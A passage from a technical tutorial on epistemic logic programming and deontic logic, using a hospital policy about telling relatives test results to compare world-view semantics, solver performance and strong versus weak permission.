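2. Delete every rule of the program T that has a K or M condition, negated or not, that is false in A.
3. Remove the remaining K and M conditions from the other rules. The result is the reduct, Tᴬ.
4. Tᴬ contains neither K nor M, so find all its answer sets with the ordinary stable-model test. If they are exactly the members of A, then A is a world view of T.

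A is a world view of T ⇔ A = { W : W is an answer set of Tᴬ }

The members of a world view are called belief sets. A program without K or M has exactly one world view, which consists of all its answer sets, because steps 2 and 3 change nothing. Epistemic specifications therefore extend answer-set programming without changing the meaning of any existing program.

A program that uses the operators K and M may have several world views. The pair `p :- not q` and `q :- not p`, which uses neither, has one world view with two belief sets, {p} and {q}. With M added, the pair `p :- not M q` and `q :- not M p` has two world views, one containing only {p} and the other only {q}. If the guess is {p} alone, `M q` is false and `M p` is true, so the rule for p becomes a fact and the rule for q disappears, which reproduces the guess. Guessing both sets together fails because `M p` and `M q` are then both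 true, so both rules disappear and neither p nor q can be derived. Some programs, such as the single rule `p :- not K p`, have no world view. Gelfond counts a formula as true in a program only if it holds in every belief set of every world view.

This definition dates from 1993 and 1994. Fandinno and colleagues, including Gelfond himself, report that the 1991 paper contained "an egregious error" in its reduct, introduced during a last-minute effort to meet the conference's deadline and page limit. The corrected version still lets some beliefs support themselves. The next section covers other researchers' proposed replacements.

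### A question about Dina

The hospital can now rewrite its third rule:

```
ask(R) :- relative(R), not K permitted(tell(R)), not K -permitted(tell(R)).
```

The guess to test is a collection of two sets. Both contain the recorded facts, `permitted(tell(ana))`, `-permitted(tell(ben))`, `ask(carl)` and `ask(dina)`. One adds `consented(dina)` and `permitted(tell(dina))`, and the other adds `refused(dina)` and `-permitted(tell(dina))`.

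Only the four copies of the `ask` rule contain K. Both sets permit telling Ana, so `K permitted(tell(ana))` is true, its negation is false, and step 2 deletes her copy. Both sets forbid telling Ben, and his copy goes for the corresponding reason. For Carl, neither set contains a permission or a prohibition, so both conditions are true and step 3 removes them. For Dina, the permission is missing from one set and the prohibition is missing from the other. Neither holds throughout the collection, so her two conditions are true as well. Besides the facts and the two unchanged rules about consent and refusal, the reduct contains:

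```
ask(carl) :- relative(carl).
ask(dina) :- relative(dina).
consented(dina) or refused(dina).
```

The first two lines put the questions about Carl and Dina in every answer set. The third line produces two answer sets, one with consent and one with refusal. These are exactly the two sets in the guess, so the guess is a world view, and `ask(dina)` holds in both of its belief sets.

The program has no world view in which Dina simply has permission. Suppose we guess a world view whose only set contains `permitted(tell(dina))` but not `ask(dina)`. `K permitted(tell(dina))` is then true, so step 2 deletes her copy of the `ask` rule. But the line about her form stays in the reduct and produces two answer sets, one of which contains a refusal, so the guess of a single set fails. Truszczyński (2011), in *Revisiting Epistemic Specifications*, uses a similar argument to show that Gelfond's own example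 has only one world view, and the argument also works for the hospital program.

Fandinno and colleagues explain such results by dividing the program into layers. The records and the rules about consent and refusal form a bottom layer, which does not use `ask`. One can compute its answer sets first, evaluate the K conditions against them, and then add whatever the `ask` rule yields. They call this property epistemic splitting, and the 1994 definition satisfies it. In a policy like the hospital's, a question about a relative therefore cannot change the verdict that prompted it.

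The rewritten rule also repairs the earlier program with both closed-world rules, in which telling Carl was permitted in one answer set and forbidden in the other. Neither verdict holds in both sets, so `ask(carl)` now holds in both. The rule does not repair the program with only one closed-world rule, because Carl has the same verdict in every answer set of that program, and K applies in the same way whether a verdict comes from an assumption or a signed form.

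One of Dina's belief sets contains both `permitted(tell(dina))` and `ask(dina)`. An assistant that loads only that belief set and looks up the permission could still give her the result while the question is pending. The rewritten `ask` rule protects the patient only if disclosure depends on `K permitted(tell(dina))`, which is false.

### The scholarship committee

The case that led Gelfond to the new operators also involved referring people. It extends the scholarship program that he and Lifschitz had published. The first three rules make a student eligible with a high grade average, eligible with a fair average and minority status, and not eligible with an average that is neither high nor fair. Under the fourth rule, students "whose eligibility is not determined by the first three rules" go to the committee.

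With two negations, that rule worked for Ann. In the 1994 paper, Gelfond adds a student named Mike, whose average is fair or high:

```
fair(mike) or high(mike).
```

In the answer set where Mike's average is high, he is eligible, so the old interview rule does not apply. In the answer set where his average is fair, no rule settles his eligibility, because nothing is on file about his minority status, so the interview rule applies. The program correctly answers "unknown" when asked whether Mike is eligible, but it also answers "unknown" when asked whether to interview him. Dina's case is worse in one respect, since neither of her answer sets contained the question.

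Gelfond's replacement has the form that the hospital borrowed:

```
interview(X) :- not K eligible(X), not K -eligible(X).
```

Both belief sets now contain `interview(mike)`. A query about his eligibility returns "unknown", and a query about the interview returns "yes". Fandinno and colleagues add the rule `appointment(X) :- K interview(X)`, which puts an appointment for Mike into both belief sets, so the program can use the referral to derive further results, as it can with any other conclusion.

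The fourth rule refers a student whose eligibility is undecided to people with the authority to decide it, so this formalism has included a rule for escalation from the start. Researchers have since used the example mainly to measure solver speed. Fandinno and Lillo (2025), in *Solving Epistemic Logic Programs Using Generate-and-Test with Propagation*, ran their solver on 145 versions of the college's problem and solved all of them within the time limit.

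An interview is only one of the consequences that a rule can attach to missing knowledge. Fandinno and Lillo open with a pair of rules under which a person is a felon if K (she broke a rule), and a suspect if neither K (she broke a rule) nor K (she did not). Shen and Eiter (2015), in *Evaluating Epistemic Negation in Answer Set Programming*, encode the presumption of innocence, which in the notation used here is:

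```
innocent(X) :- not K guilty(X).
```

Suppose one of two night porters took money from a drawer, and no one knows which. With `not guilty(X)` as the condition, each answer set would contain one guilty porter and one innocent one. With `not K guilty(X)`, both men are presumed innocent in each answer set, including the one who is guilty in that set. This is right for a legal presumption, which governs how to treat someone before a finding and is not itself a finding. Under the rule about suspects, both men are also suspects. The programmer must therefore decide what follows from not knowing in each case and write it as an explicit rule.

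### A closed-world rule that respects "or"

In the previous section, the closed-world assumption for a predicate p was the rule `-p(X) :- not p(X)`. Gelfond shows that this rule gives wrong conclusions when the records contain alternatives. In his example, a suspect who is violent and a psychopath is extremely dangerous, and a suspect who lacks either trait is not. For each trait, the police records list every suspect there is reason to think has it, so adding closed-world rules for both traits seems safe. The records list John only as violent. The program derives that he is not a psychopath and therefore not extremely dangerous, as the police intended.

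The records show only that Sam is violent or a psychopath, and he could be both. In one answer set he is violent, and because nothing there supports calling him a psychopath, the closed-world rule adds that he is not one. In the other he is a psychopath but not violent. The rule thus excludes the possibility that he is both, although the police had a reason to suspect each trait. Because Sam lacks one of the traits in each set, both sets contain `-dangerous(sam)`, and the program treats it as settled that he is not extremely dangerous. Gelfond calls this conclusion "overly optimistic".

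His alternative denies p only if no belief set contains it:

```
-p(X) :- not M p(X).
```

Take three individuals a, b and c, and the single record `p(a) or p(b)`. No belief set can contain `p(c)`, so both versions of the rule derive `-p(c)`. Neither version settles `p(a)`. Fandinno and colleagues use a longer query to separate them, which asks whether p is false of at least one of a and b:

| Query | With `-p(X) :- not p(X)` | With `-p(X) :- not M p(X)` |
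|---|---|---|
| p(c) | no | no |
| p(a) | unknown | unknown |
| -p(a) or -p(b) | yes | unknown |

The old rule gives two answer sets, {p(a), -p(b), -p(c)} and {p(b), -p(a), -p(c)}. Each contains either -p(a) or -p(b), so the answer is yes, although nobody recorded that p is false for a or for b.

With the modal rule, the guess containing {p(a), -p(c)} and {p(b), -p(c)} is a world view. `M p(a)` and `M p(b)` are both true in it, so step 2 deletes the closed-world rule for a and for b. Only the copy for c remains, and the answer sets of the reduct are exactly the two sets in the guess. Neither set contains -p(a) or -p(b), so this world view does not support a yes.

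The 1994 definition also admits two world views with a single belief set each. If we guess that {p(a), -p(b), -p(c)} is the only belief set, then `M p(b)` is false, the rule yields `-p(b)`, and the denial leaves a as the only way to satisfy the record. The guess is therefore a world view, and so is the one with a and b swapped. Both contain a denial. The query stays open only because Gelfond requires a formula to hold in every world view, and the queried formula does not hold in the one with two belief sets. If we replace M with K in the closed-world rule, the world view with two belief sets disappears, the two single-set ones remain, and the answer is yes again.

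The result for Sam is the same. The program has three world views and entails neither that he is dangerous nor that he is not.

For a program with no strong negation and exactly one stable model, Gelfond proves that the two closed-world rules give the same answers. The modal version is thus more careful about damaged records but no more careful about absent ones. The hospital can see this by applying it to permissions:

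```
-permitted(tell(R)) :- relative(R), not M permitted(tell(R)).
```

No belief set permits telling Carl, so the new rule forbids it and `ask(carl)` is no longer derived, as under the old rule. For Dina, there is still a world view with one belief set that permits telling her and one that forbids it, and both contain `ask(dina)`. But there is now a second world view. If we guess that no belief set permits telling her, the new rule forbids it. This contradicts the case in which she had consent, so only the case with the refusal remains, which confirms the guess. In this world view Dina's status is settled, so the assistant has no reason to ask. Since `ask(dina)` holds in only one of the two world views, the program no longer entails it. Definitions of a world view differ on whether to admit the second one.

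Gelfond also proves that adding the modal rule to a program without strong negation never yields new positive conclusions. With strong negation, it can. In his example, the one-rule program `q :- -p` entails q only after the closed-world rule adds `-p`. Suppose the hospital had a rule that permits telling anyone whom the patient is known not to have refused, `permitted(tell(R)) :- -refused(R)`. Applying either version of the closed-world rule to refusals would then permit the assistant to tell Carl.

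### Six statuses for an action

Gelfond noted in passing that one could split the answer "unknown" into "several more informative answers", but he did not need them for his paper. The operators K and M let us make this split. Morak (2019), in *Epistemic Logic Programs*, proposes representing a world view by assigning each atom one of three values: always true, always false, or neither. For a permission p, we can apply this to p and `-p` separately, counting a literal as always true if every belief set contains it and as always false if none does. Of the nine combinations, three are impossible and six remain, because if every belief set contains one literal, no consistent belief set can contain the other.

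Two more relatives supply examples of the statuses not yet seen. A nurse remembers ticking a box for Emil, which was either the box for consent or the box for the visitors' list, and being on the visitors' list has no bearing on disclosure. Her memory of Fay's form is similar, except that the choice is between refusal and the visitors' list:

```
consented(emil) or visitor(emil).
refused(fay) or visitor(fay).
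```

In the table, p stands for `permitted(tell(R))`. The last two columns give the belief sets that contain `ask(R)`, first with the old rule and then with the rewritten one. The hospital program used for the table has no closed-world rule.

| Status | Relative | K p | M p | K -p | M -p | `ask` with `not` | `ask` with `not K` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| permitted in all | Ana | true | true | false | false | none | none |
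| forbidden in all | Ben | false | false | true | true | none | none |
| mentioned in none | Carl | false | false | false | false | all | all |
| permitted in some, forbidden in others | Dina | false | true | false | true | none | all |
| permitted in some, unmentioned in the rest | Emil | false | true | false | false | some | all |
| forbidden in some, unmentioned in the rest | Fay | false | false | false | true | some | all |

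An action is unsettled if the program entails neither that it is permitted nor that it is forbidden, as with telling any of the last four relatives. Telling Carl is underspecified, since no belief set contains anything about it, and telling Dina is ambiguous, since the belief sets contradict each other. Emil's case is the same as Mike's at the college. The rewritten rule treats all four alike, but a designer can distinguish them with conditions from the table. The condition `not M -permitted(tell(R))`, for example, is true for Carl and Emil, because no belief set contains a prohibition on telling them, and false for Dina and Fay. A later section discusses what a system should do in each case.

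Dina's row does not show whether every belief set contains a verdict. Suppose the nurse could not remember whether she had ticked the box for consent, refusal or the visitors' list for another relative. One belief set would permit telling him, one would forbid it, and one would contain no verdict, yet the four K and M columns would match Dina's. The formula `K (p or -p)` distinguishes the two cases because it is true for Dina and false for him. In a solver that accepts K only in front of single literals, the `log` rules from the previous section can be used instead. They derive `log(R)` from either verdict, so `K log(R)` is true exactly when every belief set contains a verdict.

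The table also depends on how one defines M. According to Shen and Eiter, the 1991 paper treated `M p` as shorthand for "not K -p", with strong negation inside. This makes `M p` true whenever some belief set lacks a prohibition. No belief set contains one for Carl, so `M p` would be true for him, and so would `M -p`, for the corresponding reason. The last four rows would then have identical entries, and one could no longer use K and M to distinguish between a relative whom the records never mention and one whose form is illegible. The 1994 definition keeps the rows distinct because it requires some belief set to contain p. So does "not K not p", the form that Fandinno and Lillo use to eliminate M from programs, where the inner negation is default negation.

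## Competing definitions of a world view, and the cost of computing one

The fault in the 1994 definition appears in a program with a single rule, `p :- K p`. In the hospital's terms, the rule makes an action permitted if it is known to be permitted:

```
permitted(tell(R)) :- relative(R), K permitted(tell(R)).
```

Suppose the hospital adds this apparent truism to the program with the rewritten `ask` rule. If we guess that no belief set contains `permitted(tell(carl))`, the K condition is false and the reduct omits Carl's instance of the new rule. The reduct's belief sets then match the guess, and each contains `ask(carl)`. If we guess that every belief set contains `permitted(tell(carl))`, the K condition is true and is removed from the rule, leaving `permitted(tell(carl)) :- relative(carl)`. This rule yields the permission, so the belief sets match this guess too. The program now has a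 second world view, in which the assistant may give Carl the result and has no question to ask, although the patient never mentioned him.

For Gelfond, a program entails a statement only if the statement holds in every world view, so this program does not entail the permission. It no longer entails `ask(carl)` either. An assistant that acts on the first world view its solver returns may be acting on the wrong one.

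Fandinno and colleagues credit Teodor Przymusinski with noticing the problem, and they concede that a programmer is unlikely to write such a rule. Two sensible rules can combine into it, though:

```
disclose(R) :- K permitted(tell(R)).
permitted(tell(R)) :- disclose(R).
```

The first is the safeguard from the previous section. The second lets the assistant repeat to a relative what it has already told that relative. Together they allow a disclosure to Carl to be its own justification.

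### Repairs to the reduct

In 2011 Gelfond changed the reduct to replace a true condition `K p` with `p` instead of removing it. The reduct still removes a true condition `not K p`. Carl's rule then becomes "telling him is permitted if telling him is permitted", which yields nothing, so the self-supporting guess fails.

The nurse's note about the two sisters shows what this repair misses. Call them Gita and Hana. The patient consented to informing one of them, and suppose the hospital adds that either sister may have the result if the other is known to be entitled to it:

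```
permitted(tell(gita)) or permitted(tell(hana)).
permitted(tell(gita)) :- K permitted(tell(hana)).
permitted(tell(hana)) :- K permitted(tell(gita)).
```

The intended world view has two belief sets, one for each sister, and neither K condition is true in it. But a single belief set that permits telling both sisters also passes the 2011 test. The reduct turns the last two rules into "Gita if Hana" and "Hana if Gita", so when the first rule gives one sister, these rules add the other. *Autoepistemic Answer Set Programming* (Cabalar, Fandinno and Fariñas del Cerro, 2020) uses a program of this form as a counterexample to the 2011 definition and to Kahl and colleagues' 2015 definition.

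Kahl and colleagues replaced a true `K p` with `p` even after `not`. They wanted to change the result for the rule `p :- M p`, which has two world views under the earlier definitions, one empty and one containing p. They argued that `M p` is the easiest kind of condition to accept, since one belief set establishes it, and that the program should have only the world view with p. Other researchers want only the empty one. The choice affects permissions. A hospital that gives relatives the benefit of the doubt might write "permitted if M permitted", and under Kahl and colleagues' 2015 definition that rule alone permits telling Carl.

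Shen and Eiter's definition, usually dated 2016, filters the world views of Kahl and colleagues, discarding any for which another makes a strictly larger set of the program's `not K` statements true. For the sisters, both such statements are true in the intended world view and neither is true in the unsupported one, so the filter removes the latter. Cabalar and colleagues showed that this filter can fail. If the hospital adds the constraint `:- not K permitted(tell(gita)).`, the intended world view violates it and is eliminated. No other world view then remains to rule out the unsupported one, so the filter keeps it. The same program is a counterexample to a definition by Fariñas del Cerro, Herzig and Su, which also selects among candidates.

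### Founded world views

Until then, researchers had compared definitions on individual examples without saying exactly what "self-supported" meant. Cabalar and colleagues supplied a definition by extending a test from ordinary answer-set programming. Take a set of pairs (X, I), where I is a belief set of the world view and X is a group of atoms, at least one of them in I. The world view is unfounded if some such set exists for which no rule can justify any of the groups. A rule with an atom of X in its conclusion justifies X if:

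1. its conditions are true in I and the world view;
2. none of its ordinary positive conditions is in X;
3. I contains none of the alternatives in its conclusion that lie outside X;
4. none of its positive K conditions concerns an atom in the X of any pair in the set.

For Carl, let X contain only the permission to tell him. The consent rule fails the first requirement because no consent is on record, and the K rule fails the fourth. The world view is therefore unfounded. For the sisters, take one pair for each permission. The rule with `or` fails the third requirement, because the other sister's permission is also in the belief set, and the K rules fail the fourth.

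Cabalar and colleagues propose a semantics that combines equilibrium logic with Moore's autoepistemic logic, and they prove that its world views are exactly the world views of the 1994 semantics that are founded. The sisters' program with the constraint about Gita has no world view under their semantics.

Dina's illegible form shows a limit of the founded semantics. If we add "permitted if K permitted" to the hospital program and guess that every belief set permits telling her, the reduct contains that permission as a fact. This contradicts the case in which the patient refused, so only the case with consent remains, which confirms the guess. The resulting world view is founded, because the consent recorded in its belief sets justifies the permission. In effect, the assistant has concluded that the patient consented without being able to read the form. The 2011 and 2015 reducts avoid this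 mistake because they turn the added rule into a tautology, which leaves both readings of the form possible. Fandinno and colleagues discuss a similar program, with an added constraint, for which every definition they survey yields an apparently unsupported belief. They leave the problem open.

### Constraints and layers

Foundedness concerns where beliefs come from. Two other properties concern how the parts of a program affect one another.

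A definition satisfies subjective constraint monotonicity if adding a constraint made up only of K and M conditions can remove world views but never create one. Suppose a manager insists that Dina's case be settled:

```
:- not K permitted(tell(dina)), not K -permitted(tell(dina)).
```

The original hospital program has one world view, which violates this constraint. Under a monotonic definition, adding the constraint leaves the program with no world view, so the hospital can conclude that it cannot meet the demand. Under the definitions of Kahl and colleagues and of Shen and Eiter, the program instead has two new world views, one in which the patient consented to telling Dina and one in which he refused.

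Epistemic splitting, the layering property mentioned in the previous section, is stronger than subjective constraint monotonicity, so any definition that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. *Splitting Epistemic Logic Programs* (Cabalar, Fandinno and Fariñas del Cerro, 2018) defines it for any program with an upper layer that refers to the lower layer's atoms only through K or M. Solving the layers in turn, and joining every lower belief set to every upper one, must give the same world views as solving the whole program.

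The 2011 definition satisfies only the weaker property. Suppose a call counts as resolved if permission is known, and the hospital requires Dina's call to be resolved:

```
resolved(dina) :- K permitted(tell(dina)).
:- not resolved(dina).
```

The program has no world view when it is solved in layers, because the lower layer leaves open whether telling Dina is permitted. The 2011 reduct replaces `K permitted(tell(dina))` with `permitted(tell(dina))`, so the constraint rules out the case in which the patient refused, and the assistant concludes that she consented.

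Fandinno and colleagues summarise which definitions have which properties:

| Definition | Constraint monotonicity | Splitting | Foundedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gelfond 1994 | yes | yes | no |
| Gelfond 2011 | yes | no | no |
| Fariñas del Cerro, Herzig and Su 2015 | no | no | no |
| Kahl and colleagues 2015 | no | no | no |
| Shen and Eiter 2016 | no | no | no |
| Founded world views | yes | yes | yes |

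### The objections of 2025

The last row settles the matter only if a good definition must have these properties, which Shen and Eiter (2025), in *Refining Gelfond's Rationality Principle*, deny. Their main example, in the notation used here, is:

```
a or b.
b :- a.
c :- a.
:- not K c.
```

They read the first rule as a choice. Choosing a brings in b and c and satisfies the constraint, while choosing b yields only {b} and violates it. They therefore expect one world view, with the belief set {a, b, c}. Without the constraint, the program's only answer set is {b}, because {b} satisfies every rule and is smaller than {a, b, c}. The expected world view thus violates constraint monotonicity, and it is also unfounded.

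The disagreement is about whether a program should discard larger sets before or after it applies its constraints. Shen and Eiter make the same argument about ordinary programs without K, so accepting it means revising the 1991 definition of an answer set as well. They propose replacing the disputed properties with three principles derived from Gelfond's maxim that one should believe only what one is forced to believe. First, every atom in an answer set must have a non-circular derivation. Second, an atom is false unless that leads to inconsistency. Third, a statement in the program that something is not known counts as true unless that leads to inconsistency.

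Their reading has some appeal for search problems, where a constraint describes the solution one wants. It suits a hospital less well, because a constraint there may express a wish that the records cannot satisfy, and that wish should not count as evidence of what the patient decided.

Su (2025), in *Pearce's Characterisation in an Epistemic Domain*, attributes the problem to Gelfond's 1994 reduct. The ordinary reduct removes only default negation, but Gelfond's also removes positive K conditions, so a guess can justify itself. Su's reduct removes only `not` and leaves K in place. Su then minimises first what is true in each belief set and then what is known across them. The paper also extends Pearce's correspondence between answer sets and equilibrium models to several epistemic versions of equilibrium logic. Su does not choose a single reading of `p :- M p` and suggests that different readings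 may suit different problems. The paper adds a separate possibility operator that cannot be defined as "not K not", and the corresponding rule with this operator gives no support to p.

### Whether the dispute reaches the `ask` rule

The `ask` rule is safe if the rules about records and permissions contain neither K nor M. Those rules then form an ordinary program, which has the same single world view under all the definitions. This condition is enough under the two definitions with splitting, because the `ask` rule cannot affect the layer below it, and both give the same world view for the whole program. Since `relative(R)` is an ordinary condition in the `ask` rule, the list of relatives has to belong to the upper layer. If a lower rule also uses the list, the programmer can write `K relative(R)` instead.

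Another reason the definitions of 2011, 2015 and 2016 agree is that K appears in the `ask` rule only after `not`. The 2011 reduct treats such conditions exactly as the 1994 one does. The 2015 reduct changes Ana's condition to `not permitted(tell(ana))`, which also fails because every answer set permits telling her. Shen and Eiter's filter then has only one candidate. Su likewise considers it safe to replace a K condition with its truth value when default negation precedes it.

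The agreement ends when K or M enters the rules about permission, or when a constraint demands a verdict. The table shows whether the hospital program still entails the question about the relative named, with `M p` read as "not K not p":

| Addition | 1994 | 2011 | Kahl | Shen–Eiter | Founded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (Carl, Dina) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| permitted if K permitted (Carl) | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
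| permitted if K permitted (Dina) | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| permitted if M permitted (Carl) | no | no | no | no | no |
| forbidden if not M permitted (Dina) | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Dina's case must be settled (Dina) | no world view | no world view | no | no | no world view |

The fifth row is the modal closed-world rule from the previous section. Its second world view, in which the patient refused and the assistant has nothing to ask, is valid under three definitions. It is not valid under the reduct of Kahl and colleagues, which keeps `not permitted(tell(dina))` as a condition that each answer set must meet separately, so the case in which the patient consented reappears.

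No definition is best in every row. If a hospital wants its escalation rule to work whichever definition its solver uses, it should keep both operators out of the rules that determine permission.

### What a world view costs

Complexity theory sorts these problems into levels of difficulty. NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Σ₂ᴾ contains those whose solutions it can check quickly if it also gets instant answers to NP problems, and each higher level allows instant answers to problems from the level below. Deciding whether an ordinary program without variables has an answer set is complete for Σ₂ᴾ, meaning as hard as any problem at that level, if the program's rules may contain `or`. For epistemic programs of the same kind, deciding whether a world view exists is complete for Σ₃ᴾ under both the 1994 definition and Shen and Eiter's 2016 definition.

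Eiter, Fichte and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Logic Programs: Non-Ground and Counting Complexity*, extended the results to programs with variables, using the 2016 definition. NEXP is the counterpart of NP with exponential time, and the superscript names the class of questions that get instant answers:

| Program | Without `or` | With `or` |
|---|---|---|
| no variables | Σ₂ᴾ | Σ₃ᴾ |
| variables, fixed limit on arguments per predicate | Σ₃ᴾ | Σ₄ᴾ |
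| variables, no such limit | NEXP^NP | NEXP^Σ₂ᴾ |

Under Shen and Eiter's 2025 semantics, complexity rises as high as Σ₅ᴾ even for programs without variables. Such bounds describe the worst case for a whole class of programs. The general problem is hard because it requires searching for a world view, and a layered policy like the hospital's avoids that search.

The solver by Fandinno and Lillo uses one ordinary program to guess which K conditions are true and a second to test each guess. The test computes what holds in every answer set and checks that it matches the guess. Unlike the older method, the solver works out the consequences of a guess early, so it can drop bad candidates before testing them. In one family of programs, the older method generates 2ⁿ candidates, only one of which leads to a world view.

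They circulated the study in October 2024 and published it at a conference in 2025. It covers 326 problem instances, each with a limit of 600 seconds:

| Solver | College eligibility (145) | Yale shooting (7) | Bomb in the toilet (174) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| new version of eclingo | 145 | 7 | 131 | 283 |
| previous eclingo | 124 | 7 | 17 | 148 |
| EP-ASP, planning mode | – | 7 | 86 | 121 |
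| EP-ASP | 28 | 7 | 45 | 80 |
| selp | 60 | 5 | 8 | 73 |
| elp2qasp | 6 | 7 | 8 | 21 |

The published planning-mode total is 121, although the two results shown for it add up to 93. The last two problems ask for plans that work whatever the starting situation. On the college problem, the one with an escalation rule, the new solver averaged 18 seconds and its predecessor 134. Early propagation contributed little to that improvement. It reduced average solving time from 5.4 to 4.0 seconds and did not change the number solved. It helped more on the bomb problem, where it raised the number solved from 13 to 131.

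Choosing a solver also means choosing a definition. Eclingo computes world views under the 1994 definition, including self-supported ones, while selp uses Shen and Eiter's definition. Fandinno and Lillo point out that fast translations can reduce the 2011 and 2015 definitions to the 1994 one. A user who wants founded world views can filter eclingo's output, but this is unnecessary if no atom depends on itself through a positive K condition, because the 1994 and founded definitions then coincide.

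### Two runs of an ordinary solver

For a layered policy, the hospital does not need an epistemic solver. It can run the records and the permission rules in an ordinary one and request the cautious consequences, the statements that hold in every answer set. For the four relatives, the only verdicts among them are `permitted(tell(ana))` and `-permitted(tell(ben))`. A short script passes these to a second program as facts:

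```
known_permitted(ana).
known_forbidden(ben).

ask(R) :- relative(R), not known_permitted(R), not known_forbidden(R).
disclose(R) :- known_permitted(R).
```

Given the same list of relatives, this program outputs questions about Carl and Dina and discloses the result only to Ana. Default negation is sound here, as it was for the railway timetable, because the solver has listed every verdict that holds in all answer sets.

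Watson (2000) gave an early justification for the method in *A Splitting Set Theorem for Epistemic Specifications*, proving that a program whose layers meet a certain safety condition has exactly one world view, computable from ordinary answer sets alone. Cabalar and colleagues dropped the safety condition and proved the slightly weaker result that a layered program has at most one world view.

This method is enough if the first program contains neither K nor M and the second uses the first's results only within K or M. For conditions with M, the solver also has to compute the brave consequences, and for longer formulas the first program needs an auxiliary atom such as `log(R)`. As with any use of cautious consequences, the script must also check that the first program has an answer set.

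Two runs are not enough if a conclusion of the second program is supposed to change the first. A hospital could easily write such a rule, for example to forbid disclosure while a question is pending:

```
-permitted(tell(R)) :- ask(R).
```

In a single epistemic program, this rule leaves no world view under any of the five definitions compared above, so the program gives no answer for Ana or Carl. If the assistant asks about Carl, telling him is forbidden in every belief set, so his status is known and there is no reason to ask. If the assistant does not ask, his status is unknown and it has to ask. The hospital can avoid this circularity by giving the temporary ban its own name in the second program, as in `hold(R) :- ask(R)`, so that waiting for an answer about Carl does not count as a prohibition on telling him.

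## Writing permission, prohibition and the absence of a norm as rules

So far the hospital program has dealt only with whether the assistant may give a relative the result. A fuller policy would also cover whether it must. Suppose another relative, Ivo, phones, and the patient has written beside his name on the form that the assistant can choose whether to tell him. The assistant may tell Ivo or decline, and has no reason to ask anyone. Carl's name is still nowhere in the records. The program derives no duty to tell either man and no duty to keep the result from either. An encoding based only on duties will therefore treat them alike, although the patient explicitly left the choice about Ivo to the assistant and never mentioned Carl.

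### Optional actions and unknown ones

Deontic logic, the study of reasoning about obligation and permission, traditionally sorts actions into the obligatory, the forbidden and the optional. A program with strong negation sorts statements into those it derives, those whose falsity it derives, and the rest, which are unknown. The optional and the unknown are easy to confuse because each is the "neither" class of its scheme. However, calling an action optional is a judgement that it is neither obligatory nor forbidden, whereas a statement is unknown when the program derives neither it nor its negation.

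The schemes can be combined by treating the duty to tell and the duty to keep silent separately. The program may know that a duty exists, know that it does not, or know neither:

| | Must keep silent | Need not keep silent | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Must tell** | dilemma | obligatory | obligatory, permission not derived |
| **Need not tell** | forbidden | optional (Ivo) | no duty to tell, permission unknown |
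| **Unknown** | forbidden, no view on a duty to tell (Ben) | permitted, possibly a duty (Ana) | no norm found (Carl) |

Many deontic logics merge some of these cells because they infer that an agent may do whatever it must do. Ivo's and Carl's cases remain in different cells with or without that inference. Ana's position shows that the hospital program had a harmless gap. Her consent form establishes that the assistant may tell her, but nobody has written down whether it must.

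### Permission by grant and permission by silence

An explicit permission, usually called strong permission in the literature, is one that a norm states or entails. An implicit or weak permission is the absence of a derivable prohibition. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012), in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*, trace the distinction to the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright and argue that a theory of norms needs both. A sign reading "No admittance. Authorised personnel only" grants some people an exception to a ban, which makes sense only if somebody issued the permission. Other permissions exist because nobody has issued a ban.

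Explicit and implicit permission also behave differently when the rules change. If the hospital later forbids giving results by telephone, the implicit permission to telephone Carl disappears, but Ana's explicit permission remains in the policy and can count as an exception to the new ban.

A code's explicit permissions extend beyond those it lists. Governatori and colleagues summarise two tests from input/output logic, a formalism that represents norms as pairs of a condition and a consequence. An action is statically permitted if it follows from adding one of the granted permissions to the code's obligations. It is dynamically permitted if forbidding it would also forbid something that the code grants. Suppose the hospital permits giving Ana the whole laboratory report. Giving her the first page passes the static test because it follows from giving her the whole report. It also passes the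 dynamic test because forbidding it would also forbid giving her the whole report. David Makinson and van der Torre began this account of permission, and Olszewski, Parent and van der Torre (2023) extend it to the whole family of input/output logics in *Permissive and regulative norms in deontic logic*.

The best-known principle about implicit permission is the closure rule, that whatever is not prohibited is permitted. Governatori and Rotolo (2025), in *Deontic Argumentation*, connect it with the maxim *nullum crimen sine lege*, "no crime without a law", under which criminal law permits whatever it does not explicitly prohibit. This permission applies only within criminal law, since breaking a confidence, for example, can be wrong without being a crime.

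If "permitted" just means "not prohibited", the closure rule is true of every code but grants nobody anything. If it means that the code grants permission, the rule is an additional norm that somebody has to adopt. A legislature has good reason to adopt it for criminal law, because people need to know in advance what the state may punish, while a hospital has good reason to reject it for medical results. The earlier program built on refusals applied the rule to Carl although nobody had chosen to adopt it.

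Governatori and colleagues report that the legal philosophers Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin recognized only one prescriptive sense of permission. On this view, the distinction between weak and strong permission belongs to descriptions of a normative system and depends on how a permission arises in it. "Telling Carl is weakly permitted" then correctly describes the hospital's policy, but Alchourrón and Bulygin would not have called this permission in the full sense, because nobody has permitted anything.

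Defenders of implicit permission can answer that much of life depends on it. An assistant that needed a norm for every action could not greet a caller. Governatori and Rotolo add an argument from the burden of proof in court. A plaintiff who alleges a duty of care must justify it, while the defendant may succeed by showing that failing to act was weakly permitted. Requiring explicit permission for every omission would reverse that burden. The argument is sound where the person who wants to restrict others has to justify the restriction, but with confidential information the burden usually falls on the person who wants to disclose it.

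### Computing both in defeasible logic

Governatori and colleagues compute the two permissions in defeasible logic, in which a rule's conclusion holds unless a competing rule defeats it. A programmer can rank the rules. The hospital's policy becomes:

consented(R) ⇒ᴾ tell(R)

refused(R) ⇒ᴼ ¬tell(R)

The superscript P marks a rule that grants permission and O one that imposes a duty. The logic can prove a duty or permission, and it can also refute one, which means showing that every attempt to prove it fails. The definitions are:

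a is weakly permitted ⇔ the theory refutes the duty to do ¬a

a is strongly permitted ⇔ the theory proves the permission for a

Proving a permission from a rule requires an applicable permissive rule, and a stronger rule must defeat each applicable duty to do the opposite. The recorded facts must neither deny the permission nor assert the opposite duty. Ana is therefore strongly permitted to hear the result, and strong permission always implies weak permission. Ben has neither, and Carl has only weak permission. For Ivo, the hospital would add one permissive rule for telling and another for not telling, which do not conflict in this logic.

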